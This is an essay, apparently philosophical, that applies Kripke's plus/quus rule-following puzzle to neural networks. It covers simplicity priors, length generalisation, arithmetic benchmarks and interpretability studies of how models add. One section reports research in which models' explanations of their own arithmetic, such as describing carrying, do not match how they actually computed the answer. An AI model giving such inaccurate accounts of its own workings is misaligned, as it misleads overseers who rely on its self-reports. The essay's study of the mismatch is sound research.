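If plus takes 100 bits to describe and quus takes 115, and the n = 3,249 examples come from the pairs of numbers below 57, then the limit on the error rate is about 10.5% for plus and 11.3% for quus. Both limits are correct because they concern only further sums of numbers below 57, where neither function gives a wrong answer. The guarantee explains why a short rule that fits the data will probably fit more data of the same kind, but it gives no reason to answer 125 rather than 5 for 68 + 57.

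### Simple in which language?

The figure of 15 bits depends on the choice of language. To see this, take another invented function, "flus":

x flus y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57

x flus y = x + y, otherwise

In a language with built-in words for plus and the constant 5, quus is "plus if both numbers are below 57, otherwise 5". In a language with built-in words for quus and flus, plus is "quus if both numbers are below 57, otherwise flus", which has the same form. If the extra clause takes 15 bits, a learner using the quus-and-flus language will favour quus by 32,768 to 1. Goodman found the same symmetry between green and grue.

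The standard reply from computer science does not resolve this worry. A program of fixed length can translate any general-purpose programming language into any other, so changing the language changes the length of a description by at most a fixed amount. With enough data, that amount usually stops mattering. But no number of sums of numbers below 57 can distinguish plus from quus. Their descriptions differ in length by only a fixed number of bits, and a change of language can reverse which one is shorter.

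This is less of a problem for the inductive question, because a network's design makes some functions easy to express and others hard, and experimenters can measure which without first agreeing on the best language. But they cannot assume that the functions a network expresses easily are the ones we consider simple. Even the compression method that Mingard and colleagues used, applied to the table of sums row by row, would not clearly rank addition as simpler than quus, because two-thirds of the answers in the quus table are the same number.

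Kripke mentions the worry that simplicity is relative, and that a Martian might find quus simpler than plus. He thinks the appeal to simplicity fails for a more basic reason. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about something we cannot observe directly, such as electrons, but someone who could observe all the facts about electrons would not need it. The sceptic has already granted the speaker access to all the facts about herself, so there is no hidden fact about what she meant that simplicity could be evidence for. This is a good objection to using simplicity to answer the constitutive question. It does not affect the experiments, because there simplicity is part of what causes a network's output, and nobody uses it as evidence of what the network means.

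David Lewis gave simplicity a different role in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties, such as mass and charge, are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Being green is less natural than having a certain mass, and being grue is less natural still. On his account, a speaker means by a word whatever best combines naturalness with fit to her use of it. Addition fits her use of "plus" as well as quus does and is more natural, so she means addition. Kripke's objection to using simplicity as evidence does not apply, because naturalness is part of what makes it true that she means addition. The proposal also selects a language for measuring simplicity, since Lewis later suggested that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

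David Lewis's view assumes that the world itself ranks properties as more or less natural, which many philosophers reject. It is also unclear how a ranking based on mass and charge would extend to arithmetic. Even if Lewis is right about meaning, his account does not predict what a network will do, because the functions a network expresses most easily need not be the natural ones. If a network trained on small sums outputs 5 for 68 + 57, the naturalness of addition might justify calling that a mistake, but it did not influence the network's weights.

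### When one example is enough

Another approach is to state conditions under which a few short examples determine every longer case. Owen Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) start from quus in *Filter Equivariant Functions* and look for such conditions on functions that turn one list into another, for example by reversing it.

They use two conditions, filter-equivariance and map-equivariance. Filtering a list means removing every item that fails some test, for instance every odd number. A function is filter-equivariant if filtering the list before applying the function always gives the same result as filtering the output. A function is map-equivariant if the same holds for changing every item by a single rule, for instance adding 1 to every number.

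Suppose we know that a function meets both conditions and turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], and we want to know what it does to [2, 4, 3]. By replacing items, we find that it turns [2, 4] into [4, 2] and [4, 3] into [3, 4]. The filter condition requires that removing one item from the answer for [2, 4, 3] leaves the answer for the shorter list. So removing 4 must leave [3, 2], removing 3 must leave [4, 2], and removing 2 must leave [3, 4]. Only [3, 4, 2] passes all three tests. A quus-like function that reversed pairs but left [2, 4, 3] unchanged would fail, because removing 4 from its answer leaves [2, 3] instead of [3, 2]. Owen Lewis and colleagues prove that the same method works for lists of any length.

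Only two functions meet both of the proof's conditions and return a list of the same length: the one that reverses the list and the one that leaves it unchanged. The example is needed only to rule out one of them. The conditions also exclude rules that people can easily follow. One case from the paper is a function that returns the first item once, the second twice and the third three times, so that [3, 7, 5] becomes [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. It fails because removing 7 before applying the function gives [3, 5, 5], but removing it afterwards gives [3, 5, 5, 5]. The theorem does not cover addition either, because a filter-equivariant function never returns an item that was not in the original list.

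The paper describes its contribution as mathematical and says that its symmetries "could be subject to skeptical regress". Someone who doubts that the reversing rule continues in the ordinary way can equally doubt that it meets the filter condition on long lists. Engineers might still use the result by building such symmetries into a network as an inductive bias, though the paper leaves that for later work.

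### Position and sameness

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, a preprint by He and Wu (2027), places its condition on the learner. It compares two ways of learning to reverse a string of symbols. One learner stores each symbol with its position number and looks the positions up in reverse order. If it has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, it has never dealt with position 41, and its training doesn't determine what it will do there.

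The other learner moves a counter up one step for each symbol it takes in and down one step for each symbol it outputs. Before each output, it looks up the symbol it recorded when the counter last stood where it stands now. It uses the counter only to check whether two readings are the same. Its next step depends on whether it is taking in symbols or answering, which symbol it is receiving, and which symbol it has looked up. That makes eight possible situations, all of which already occur with strings of length 2, so a string of 500 symbols produces no new ones.

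A theorem by He and Wu has one part for quantities they call coordinates and another for those they call coincidences. A coordinate, such as a position or a count, keeps taking new values as inputs get longer. A coincidence indicates only whether two things are the same, so it has two possible values at any input length.

If a learner's answers depend on a coordinate, then for any training length there is a second learner that gives the same answers on all the training inputs and a different answer on some longer input. The second learner differs only in its answer at a value of the coordinate that no training input produces. The training examples don't distinguish the two, and a large network could turn out to be either.

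If a learner's behaviour depends only on coincidences, the current symbol, and a finite stock of internal states and stored records, it can meet only finitely many situations, so only finitely many rules are possible for it. Each wrong rule has a shortest finite input on which it fails, and because there are finitely many wrong rules, these inputs have a maximum length. Any learner of this kind that is right on every input up to that length is right on every input its memory can hold.

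That length may be large and grows with the number of internal states. Suppose the correct procedure needs 2 states. A learner with 24 states can run the same procedure while counting the symbols it has read, answer correctly on inputs of up to ten symbols, and give a wrong answer at eleven. He and Wu prove this in a lemma they call "room for a quus". The guarantee therefore begins only at lengths greater than the learner can count to with its spare states.

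### A quus that nobody designed

He and Wu tested the theory on a machine with two parts. The memory consists of counters with cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps, which together give 2,310 different readings. A small neural network, the controller, moves the counters and receives the records that the memory returns, but not the readings. He and Wu built the memory from their theory and trained only the controller. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the machine solved nine of fifteen tasks at lengths from 41 to 500. The Transformers (the type of network behind language models) that they trained for comparison all failed on five of these nine, including binary addition.

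They then repeated the training with shorter examples. Training on sums of up to ten symbols produced a quus, even though sums of up to nine symbols already include every situation that a correct procedure for binary addition has to handle. The machine's answers matched addition on the sums it was trained on but departed from it on longer ones, more often at the higher digits. The controller evidently had enough spare states to fit short sums in some other way. When the training sums had up to twenty symbols, the departure almost disappeared. Those machines scored between 97.5 and 99.1% at lengths from 41 to 500 and got at least 99.2% of sums of two 100-digit binary numbers exactly right.

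Kripke invented his function to make a philosophical point, but here ordinary training produced a similar one. Its errors became more frequent at higher digits, whereas those in Kripke's function begin all at once at a threshold. Longer examples largely removed the problem, as one would expect if it was due to underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

He and Wu also propose a way to predict such failures from short inputs. They shift every counter reading, or the step number if the controller receives one, by the same amount. If the answers change, the machine's behaviour depends on a coordinate. Among controllers given the step number, those that had learned tasks such as reversing and copying changed at most 0.05% of their answers under the shift and remained exact at length 500. Those that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, changed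 33 to 55% of their answers, and their accuracy fell to between 29 and 67% when the step number took the values it has at length 500. This test comes close to answering the inductive question, although the evidence so far comes from one preprint about one unusual design. Because He and Wu supplied the memory, the experiments also do not show that an ordinary network would develop one like it.

### What the sceptic can still say

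The machine's memory has a finite range. After 2,310 steps the counters return to their starting position, and the machine starts to confuse symbols that lie 2,310 places apart. He and Wu predict the accuracy of reversal on random strings of n binary digits, where L is the range and n is greater than L, as

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With L = 2,310, a string of 4,620 digits should come out 75% correct, and the measurements closely follow the predicted curve. So the machine's behaviour agrees with reversal up to a certain length and differs from it beyond that, just as quus agrees with addition up to 57.

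He and Wu say that the rule is intact and only the memory has run out. To support this, they replaced the cycles with longer ones after training, and the same controllers reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Their description is reasonable and gives engineers a practical way to extend the machine. But the longer memory is also finite, and the sceptic can ask why the machine with that memory, rather than the original, shows which rule the controller was following.

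He and Wu also say that their result answers Kripke directly, because a disposition that depends only on coincidences determines plus rather than quus for numbers beyond those the machine has met. Within the memory's range, the disposition does determine what the machine will output. But a wrong rule in the theorem is one whose answers differ from those of the task the experimenters chose. The controller that departed from addition on long sums also worked through a table of situations and actions, which determined its outputs just as firmly, and nothing in that table makes those outputs mistakes.

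The sceptic can also make a weaker reply by asking what "same" means when the machine checks whether two readings are the same. This works against a speaker who explains her rule in words, because the sceptic can reinterpret them, but it has little force against a mechanism, because whether the mechanism finds a matching record doesn't depend on what anyone means by "same".

He and Wu suggest that Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, goes wrong because his next step depends on the size of his numbers. That may well be the cause, but the pupil could accept this explanation and still insist that the order "+2" meant that he should take the size into account.

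## What have networks learned when they learn to add?

Addition is Kripke's main example, and it also suits experiments because answers are easy to check and there are always new sums to try. Researchers have tested networks on sums unlike those in their training, and have examined the networks' internal workings to find out how they produce their answers.

### Sums longer than the training examples

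Barman and colleagues took small language models that had already learned from ordinary text and trained each one on 50,000 sums, with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested the models on longer numbers to measure length generalisation, the ability to apply a learned procedure correctly to inputs longer than any in training. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

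| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number encoding | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
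| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

In the last two rows, the model had help. The added encoding gives each number's value in a form that makes its decimal digits easy to recover. The column labels mark which digits belong in the same column but don't show how to carry. The labels alone raised accuracy on the longest sums from 0% to 34.2%, so part of the difficulty with long sums must be lining up the digits.

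Barman and colleagues regard each kind of help as an inductive bias that extends the range of correct answers without determining how the model will go on beyond that range. They also concede that the test mixes two abilities, since a model has to represent a longer number before it can add it.

### Using a formula again

Another of their experiments tests whether a model can find a formula and reuse it. It uses 214 pairs of word problems, and the problems in each pair have the same structure but different stories and numbers. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so her income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

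Qwen3-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, solved 91.6% of the matching problems directly, and Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion, solved 90.2%. When they had to write a formula for the original problem and then apply it to the matching one, their scores fell to 86.9% and 72.0%, which widened the gap between them from 1.4 to 14.9 percentage points.

The team then enlarged the quantities until the biggest number in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score with its own formula fell to 43.5%. Of the 191 problems for which it had found the correct formula, it solved 181 with numbers of ordinary size but only 90 with the enlarged ones. When the team gave it the same enlarged values without asking it to use its formula, it scored 45.3%, hardly better, so it seems to have failed at the arithmetic rather than at using a formula. The team ran the Qwen models with their reasoning mode off,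 and no model in the study had more than 70 billion weights, so these scores don't show what the largest systems can do.

### Strange digits and swapped numbers

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues tested twelve language models on adding numbers of up to 20 digits. They argued that a system with a real grasp of addition would get B + A right whenever it got A + B right, and could still add if letters replaced the ten digits. Its accuracy might fall as the numbers got longer, but would not rise again at even greater lengths.

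None of this held for the models in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of sums right with ordinary digits and 7.5% when letters replaced the digits. Some smaller models got about a fifth of the pairs of numbers right in one order and wrong in the other. Many models did worse on numbers of four to six digits and then better on numbers of eight to ten. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns of tokens and have not learned the rule.

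The test with letters is their best evidence, because addition does not depend on which marks stand for the numbers. But a person who had just learned ten new digits would also add slowly and make many mistakes, and nobody would say she had forgotten how to add. Written reasoning helped. On the step of adding individual digits, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.8% with letters, while a related model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, scored 42.9%.

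The evidence about order is weaker than it looks. The team sampled ten answers to each sum, choosing tokens with some randomness, and counted a pair if the mismatch appeared in at least five. For Qwen2.5-7B this gave 3,961 pairs out of 50,000, but only 151 when the mismatch had to appear in all ten. If the model had learned a function in which the order of the numbers matters, far more of those pairs should have remained.

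Yan and colleagues also found that stating the rules of addition in the prompt, along with examples, made most of the models worse. They report a drop of 29.49% for Qwen2.5-7B. Asking a model to explain its method before calculating barely changed its accuracy.

### Dropped carries and shifted digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested addition in leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The version that could run code usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and made mistakes only when it did not use the program or copied the result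 incorrectly.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the error rates are probably out of date. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Misalignment and close carry errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

In a misalignment error, the answer begins as if one of the numbers had moved sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a misaligned answer might start with the digits of 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, in which the larger number has moved one place to the left. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. For example, it might give an answer in the twenties for 11 + 19.

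Misalignment depends partly on how the software splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5's splits them into groups of three digits, with one or two digits left over if the length is not a multiple of three. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate at lengths that are multiples of three. This weakens Yan and colleagues' argument that uneven accuracy shows the lack of a general rule, because a system could apply the same rule at every length and still misread numbers of some lengths more often than others.

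Close carry errors seem to be independent of one another. If so, a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p will get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, that is 74% for 15 close carries and 67% for 20. Bie and colleagues compared this formula with the mistakes models made on sums, typically about 75 digits long, that had exactly 15 close carries. It matched several models well but not perfectly, since some were more reliable at the last carry than it predicts.

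### Addition by rotation

A network's mistakes can suggest how it adds, but they cannot show how it gets the right answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer a trained network by working out what its parts compute. They look for patterns in its weights and intermediate values, form a hypothesis about its method, and then alter or remove parts to see whether the output changes as predicted.

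The best-known result on arithmetic in mechanistic interpretability comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, so that 112 + 1 gives 0. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

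The network had learned to add by turning through angles. An ordinary clock shows how this works for 8 + 6:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30° an hour, 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0).
2. Combine the angles with the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°.
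3. For each possible answer, turn back by its angle and take the cosine of what is left. For 2, nothing is left and the score is 1. For 1 and 3, there are 30° left and the score is 0.87.
4. Output the answer with the highest score, which is 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring numbers would be only about 3° apart and get almost the same score. The trained network used five circles, on which adding 1 rotates by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times that angle. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the number next to it about −2.

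Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

They also followed how the method developed during training. The network first memorised the training sums. The rotations then grew stronger alongside the memorised answers, and finally a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised. Without such a penalty, grokking did not occur. So for thousands of passes, the network computed a function that agreed with addition on every training sum and disagreed with it on most others, much like quus. The network received no new examples to correct this, and an inductive bias finally led it to addition.

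*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that similar networks may add in another way. It calls the method described above "the Clock" and the other method "the Pizza". The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 12 + 2 both equal 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1, so both midpoints are on the line from 7 to 1. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

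People can follow the same rule for addition using different procedures, such as adding in columns, on their fingers or with an abacus. A Clock network and a Pizza network also use different procedures, but that is no reason to deny that either network adds.

### How language models add

The network that adds modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so its makers could test them all. Language models learn ordinary addition, which has infinitely many sums, from text that is mostly about other things.

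Researchers disagree about how orderly the learned method is. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues call it a "bag of heuristics". On their account, a sum activates several separate, unreliable mechanisms, and the model gives the correct answer because they all raise its probability. They mainly studied Llama models, on sums short enough for the answer to be a single token. Deng, Li and colleagues reached a similar view by studying multiplication in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024). Their models quickly learned the first and last digits of a product but struggled with the middle ones, which suggests that the models learned the easiest shortcuts first.

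In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported a method closer to the Clock in language models, which also represent numbers as positions on circles, with periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced how one model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses such circles to answer questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than adding modulo 12 to match the cycle of months.

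Researchers showed this by copying internal values from one question into another. When they copied the values for the result of "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question. They also copied values from questions about months into ordinary sums. The model never output a month, and in over 60% of cases it output the number they predicted or that number plus 100.

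Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the group with period 2 indicates an even number and the group with period 10 indicates a last digit of 2, while longer periods distinguish 22 from numbers such as 12 and 32. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

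Each group leaves many answers open, so it could count as an unreliable heuristic, but together the groups come close to a systematic procedure. The bag of heuristics and the trigonometry may therefore partly describe the same thing. However, Feucht and colleagues studied a single model, and their sums used numbers only up to 100. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, had not learned a general rule for sums of different lengths.

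There is also some evidence of column addition. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) studied LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal values. Early layers contained the layout of the problem, and middle layers contained the sums of individual digits and whether to carry.

A successful probe shows that a network contains information about a sum, but the network may still add incorrectly. Barman and colleagues trained a probe to read the last digit of a sum from inside Llama-3.2-1B. The probe was right 12.7% of the time for the plain version and 84.8% for the version with an added number encoding. But that second version got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

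The representation a network learns also depends on details that have little to do with addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes networks trained only on sums. On sums of nine-digit numbers, two different training methods led to the same circles, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. When each three-digit number was a single token, the representation varied with the training method and with the random numbers used in training. The paper's explanation is a case of underdetermination, because the single-token sums fit addition modulo 1000 and addition modulo 1111 equally well.

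### The method a model describes

Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit procedure for adding. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes the new digit in front of the answer so far, and removes the last digits. The models had to record the state of the calculation at every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums.

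The model's records of its steps rarely matched its answers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the last digits correctly each time but wrote a 0 in front of the answer at every step, so its final record amounted to 100,000. It then stated the correct sum, 96,460. Over all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched its own final record, and its recorded carries were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

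So the model must have found most of its correct sums in some other way. The procedure still helped, because at 35 digits the model scored only 26% when asked for the sum alone. Writing out the shrinking numbers may have helped the model keep track of the digits, even though it recorded the wrong results.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that nobody had told how to add. As the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum, and another determines from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

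Both results bear on the difference between following a rule and conforming to one. Like Child's rule-follower, the language model gives the right kind of reason, but that reason does not describe how it produced its answer. People have no access to the workings of their brains either, and someone who explains why 36 + 59 is 95 is usually justifying the answer, not reporting what her neurons did. The model's explanation is correct as a justification but false as an account of how the model got the answer, so such explanations are not evidence that a model is acting because of the rule it states.

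### A different rule, or the right one badly executed?

Teachers also have to work out why a child got an answer wrong. A child who has learned the wrong procedure, such as always taking the smaller digit from the larger, will say that 52 − 17 is 45 and go wrong in the same way on similar problems. Another child, who knows how to subtract but forgets to borrow when she is tired, has made a slip and will probably find it when she checks her work.

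The plain-text models that Barman and colleagues trained on short sums seem to have learned something other than addition. If they were adding and making occasional slips, their accuracy would fall gradually as the numbers got longer. Suppose Llama-3.2-1B got 90% of 15-digit sums right, and its errors were independent slips that were equally likely at every digit. It would then slip on about 0.7% of digits and should get about 89% of 17-digit sums right. It actually got 0.1% of 16- and 17-digit sums right. The experiment with column labels suggests that trouble in reading longer numbers may explain much of this drop. But a method that works only for numbers of a familiar length is still a different method from addition, and the machine built by He and Wu also departed from addition when its training sums were too short.

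The commercial models' mistakes look much more like slips. Close carry errors occur largely at random, and a misaligned answer often begins like a correct sum of the wrong numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that some errors arose after the addition. Llama-3.1-8B often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". When they copied its internal values from such questions into an ordinary sum, the model produced the correct total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

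The comparison with people has limits. Few people could add two 50-digit numbers in their heads, but most could on paper, which makes up for their limited memory. Ordinary step-by-step working did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way, as it got 14% of 35-digit sums right with it and 26% without. Running code helps a model as a calculator helps a person, but Python does the carrying, so a correct answer shows only that the model recognised a sum and passed on the right numbers. People can also often find their own mistakes, but these experiments did not ask the models to check their answers.

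Calling an error a slip assumes that addition is the rule. Bie and colleagues sorted the mistakes by comparing each answer with the standard column method. This would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic. But for predicting and repairing a model, "addition with slips" is more useful than a description of some complicated function that the model computes correctly, because it is shorter and indicates where to look for the fault.

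## Can a model's dispositions or internal workings fix what it means?

A wrong digit in a sum is a mistake only if something makes addition the rule. Many philosophers look for that something in the individual speaker, either in what she would say or in how her mind works. Their proposals are easier to try out on a network than on a person, because engineers can run and inspect a network as they like.

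### What a speaker would say

According to simple dispositionalism, a speaker means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum whenever someone asks her for x + y. Her dispositions cover more cases than her past use does, because she can have a disposition she never exercises, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. She may be disposed to answer 68 + 57 with "125" even if nobody ever asks her.

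Kripke has three objections to the view that a speaker's dispositions fix what she means. The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can define a function, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls skaddition, that equals addition for every pair of numbers she could handle and gives 5 for all other pairs. Everything she is disposed to say fits skaddition as well as it fits addition.

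The second objection is that if dispositions determine meaning, regular mistakes count as correct answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct.

The third objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, while Kripke is asking what she should say. He thought almost all objections to dispositionalism come down to this one. Since philosophers dispute whether a word's meaning implies anything about how someone should use it, the first two objections are safer to rely on.

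All three apply to a language model. It can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so some sums are too long for it. It also makes mistakes. Llama-3.2-1B got almost no sums right once the numbers were longer than the 15 digits it had trained on. A simple dispositionalist must say that this model means a function that mostly agrees with addition up to 15 digits and then departs from it. That claim is not absurd for Llama-3.2-1B, but a similar claim is much less plausible for Claude Opus 4.1, because its close carry errors occur largely at random. A model that sometimes outputs 125 and sometimes 135 for the same sum is not disposed to compute any single function.

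### Better conditions

The obvious repair is to ask what the speaker would say under ideal conditions. Kripke thinks this leads to a dilemma. If we describe the conditions physically, for example by adding a great deal of matter to her brain and greatly lengthening her life, we have no idea what she would say, since she might go mad or start to follow a quus-like rule. If we suppose that she has the means to carry out her intentions about large numbers, we are assuming that her intentions are about addition, which the sceptic questions.

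Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are also infinite in a sense. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answers that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, while a person who could handle the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that does not give her the potential to become world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes add that the claim is that she has no such extended dispositions, not that we can't know what they are.

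With a network, engineers can sometimes do the experiment that Kripke thought hopeless. He and Wu gave their machine a longer memory after training, and its controllers then reversed a million symbols. But they chose that memory with reversal in mind. If they had fitted one that mixed up symbols past the old limit, the same controllers would have produced different outputs there. The best reason for calling the memory they chose ideal is that it works as the original did within the original's range, but the sceptic will ask what counts as working in the same way.

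### One column at a time

Jared Warren argued in 2020 that someone can have a disposition to carry out a long procedure by having dispositions to carry out its simple steps. Column addition shows how this would work. At each column a person looks at two digits and at whether she has carried a 1. She then writes a digit and either carries a 1 or does not. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible situations. For 68 + 57 she goes through three of them:

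1. In the units column she sees 8 and 7 with nothing carried. She writes 5 and carries 1.
2. In the tens column she sees 6 and 5 with a 1 carried. She writes 2 and carries 1.
3. In the hundreds column there are no digits, which she treats as two zeros, and a 1 carried. She writes 1, which completes 125.

Adding two numbers with a million digits each involves the same 200 situations, repeated many more times. Sums of numbers below 100 produce all 200, but sums of numbers below 57 produce only 136. Step 2 above is not among the 136, because it needs a 6 in the tens column and no number below 57 has one. Kripke's speaker has therefore never carried out that step in a sum, but she may well be disposed to do so.

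This proposal avoids some of the problems with Blackburn's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Blackburn already assumes a speaker follows rules when he mentions the procedures she is disposed to use. We can describe the steps of column addition without that assumption, as responses to marks on paper. For example, when she sees an "8" above a "7", she writes a "5". She also doesn't need an enormous brain, since the paper holds the long numbers and she looks at a few marks at a time.

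She will still die before she reaches the trillionth column, so the sceptic can propose a rule that changes there and say that her dispositions do not exclude it. Warren needs her response to depend on the digits and the carry, whatever the column's position. He and Wu drew the same distinction between coincidences and coordinates. If position makes no difference to how she responds, the trillionth column is not a new situation for her, and it is reasonable to say that her disposition covers it.

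Slips are a bigger problem. If she gets 99.9% of steps right, she will get a 1,000-column sum right only about 37% of the time, and she will almost certainly get much longer sums wrong. Warren therefore considers only normal situations, in which she is clearheaded and nothing inside or outside her, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. He also requires the disposition to be stable, so that the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions.

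The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, with this stable disposition, she may mean addition and answer correctly, or mean some quus-like function and answer incorrectly. It argues that the definition of a normal situation could exclude every such function only by mentioning that she means addition. This seems too quick, because Warren identifies meaning addition with having the disposition. He can therefore deny that the second case is possible, much as a chemist denies that there could be H₂O that is not water. But he still has to give a reason to accept the identification.

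Smith is a better counterexample, because she forgets to carry even when she is sober and rested. Henry Jackman's version of dispositionalism may account for her case. Jackman thinks what someone means depends on all their dispositions together. He argues that Kripke's objections work only if each word gets its meaning from a separate disposition. Smith may also be disposed to put two groups of 19 marbles together, count 38, and withdraw her answer that 19 + 19 is 28. Those dispositions would be evidence that she means addition.

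Warren's proposal suits some machines better than others. The machine that He and Wu built repeats the same steps, as does an ordinary computer program for long addition. Column addition produces the units digit first, but a language model that gives only the answer starts with the leading digit, so it cannot be writing each digit as it adds that column. A model that writes out its working is more promising, but the steps that Qwen3-32B recorded seldom matched its answers.

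It is also hard to say what a normal situation is for a network, which never gets tired or drunk. Faulty hardware can interfere with its answers, and so can the random choice of tokens, which engineers can remove by always taking the most probable one. But the mistakes that remain come from the same weights as the correct answers, with nothing interfering.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes a speaker's knowledge of her language (competence) from what she says (performance), which also depends on her memory and attention. If meaning addition is a matter of competence, her mistakes need not show that she means something else. Kripke doubted that this distinction would help. He wrote that if statements about rule-following neither state facts nor explain behaviour, linguists need to reconsider the idea of competence.

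Chomsky thought this was the most interesting of the general criticisms of his programme and gave it a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986). McNally and McNally, in *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, test his answer on word order. On Chomsky's account, children are born with general principles of grammar and with some settings left open. One setting determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Competence in English includes having the verb-first setting. Suppose a speaker who has always used English word order suddenly says "I the book to John gave" and insists that she is going on as before. Perhaps her setting was always "verb first, except when talking about a book". McNally and McNally argue that all Chomsky's evidence for the ordinary setting is also consistent with the odd one.

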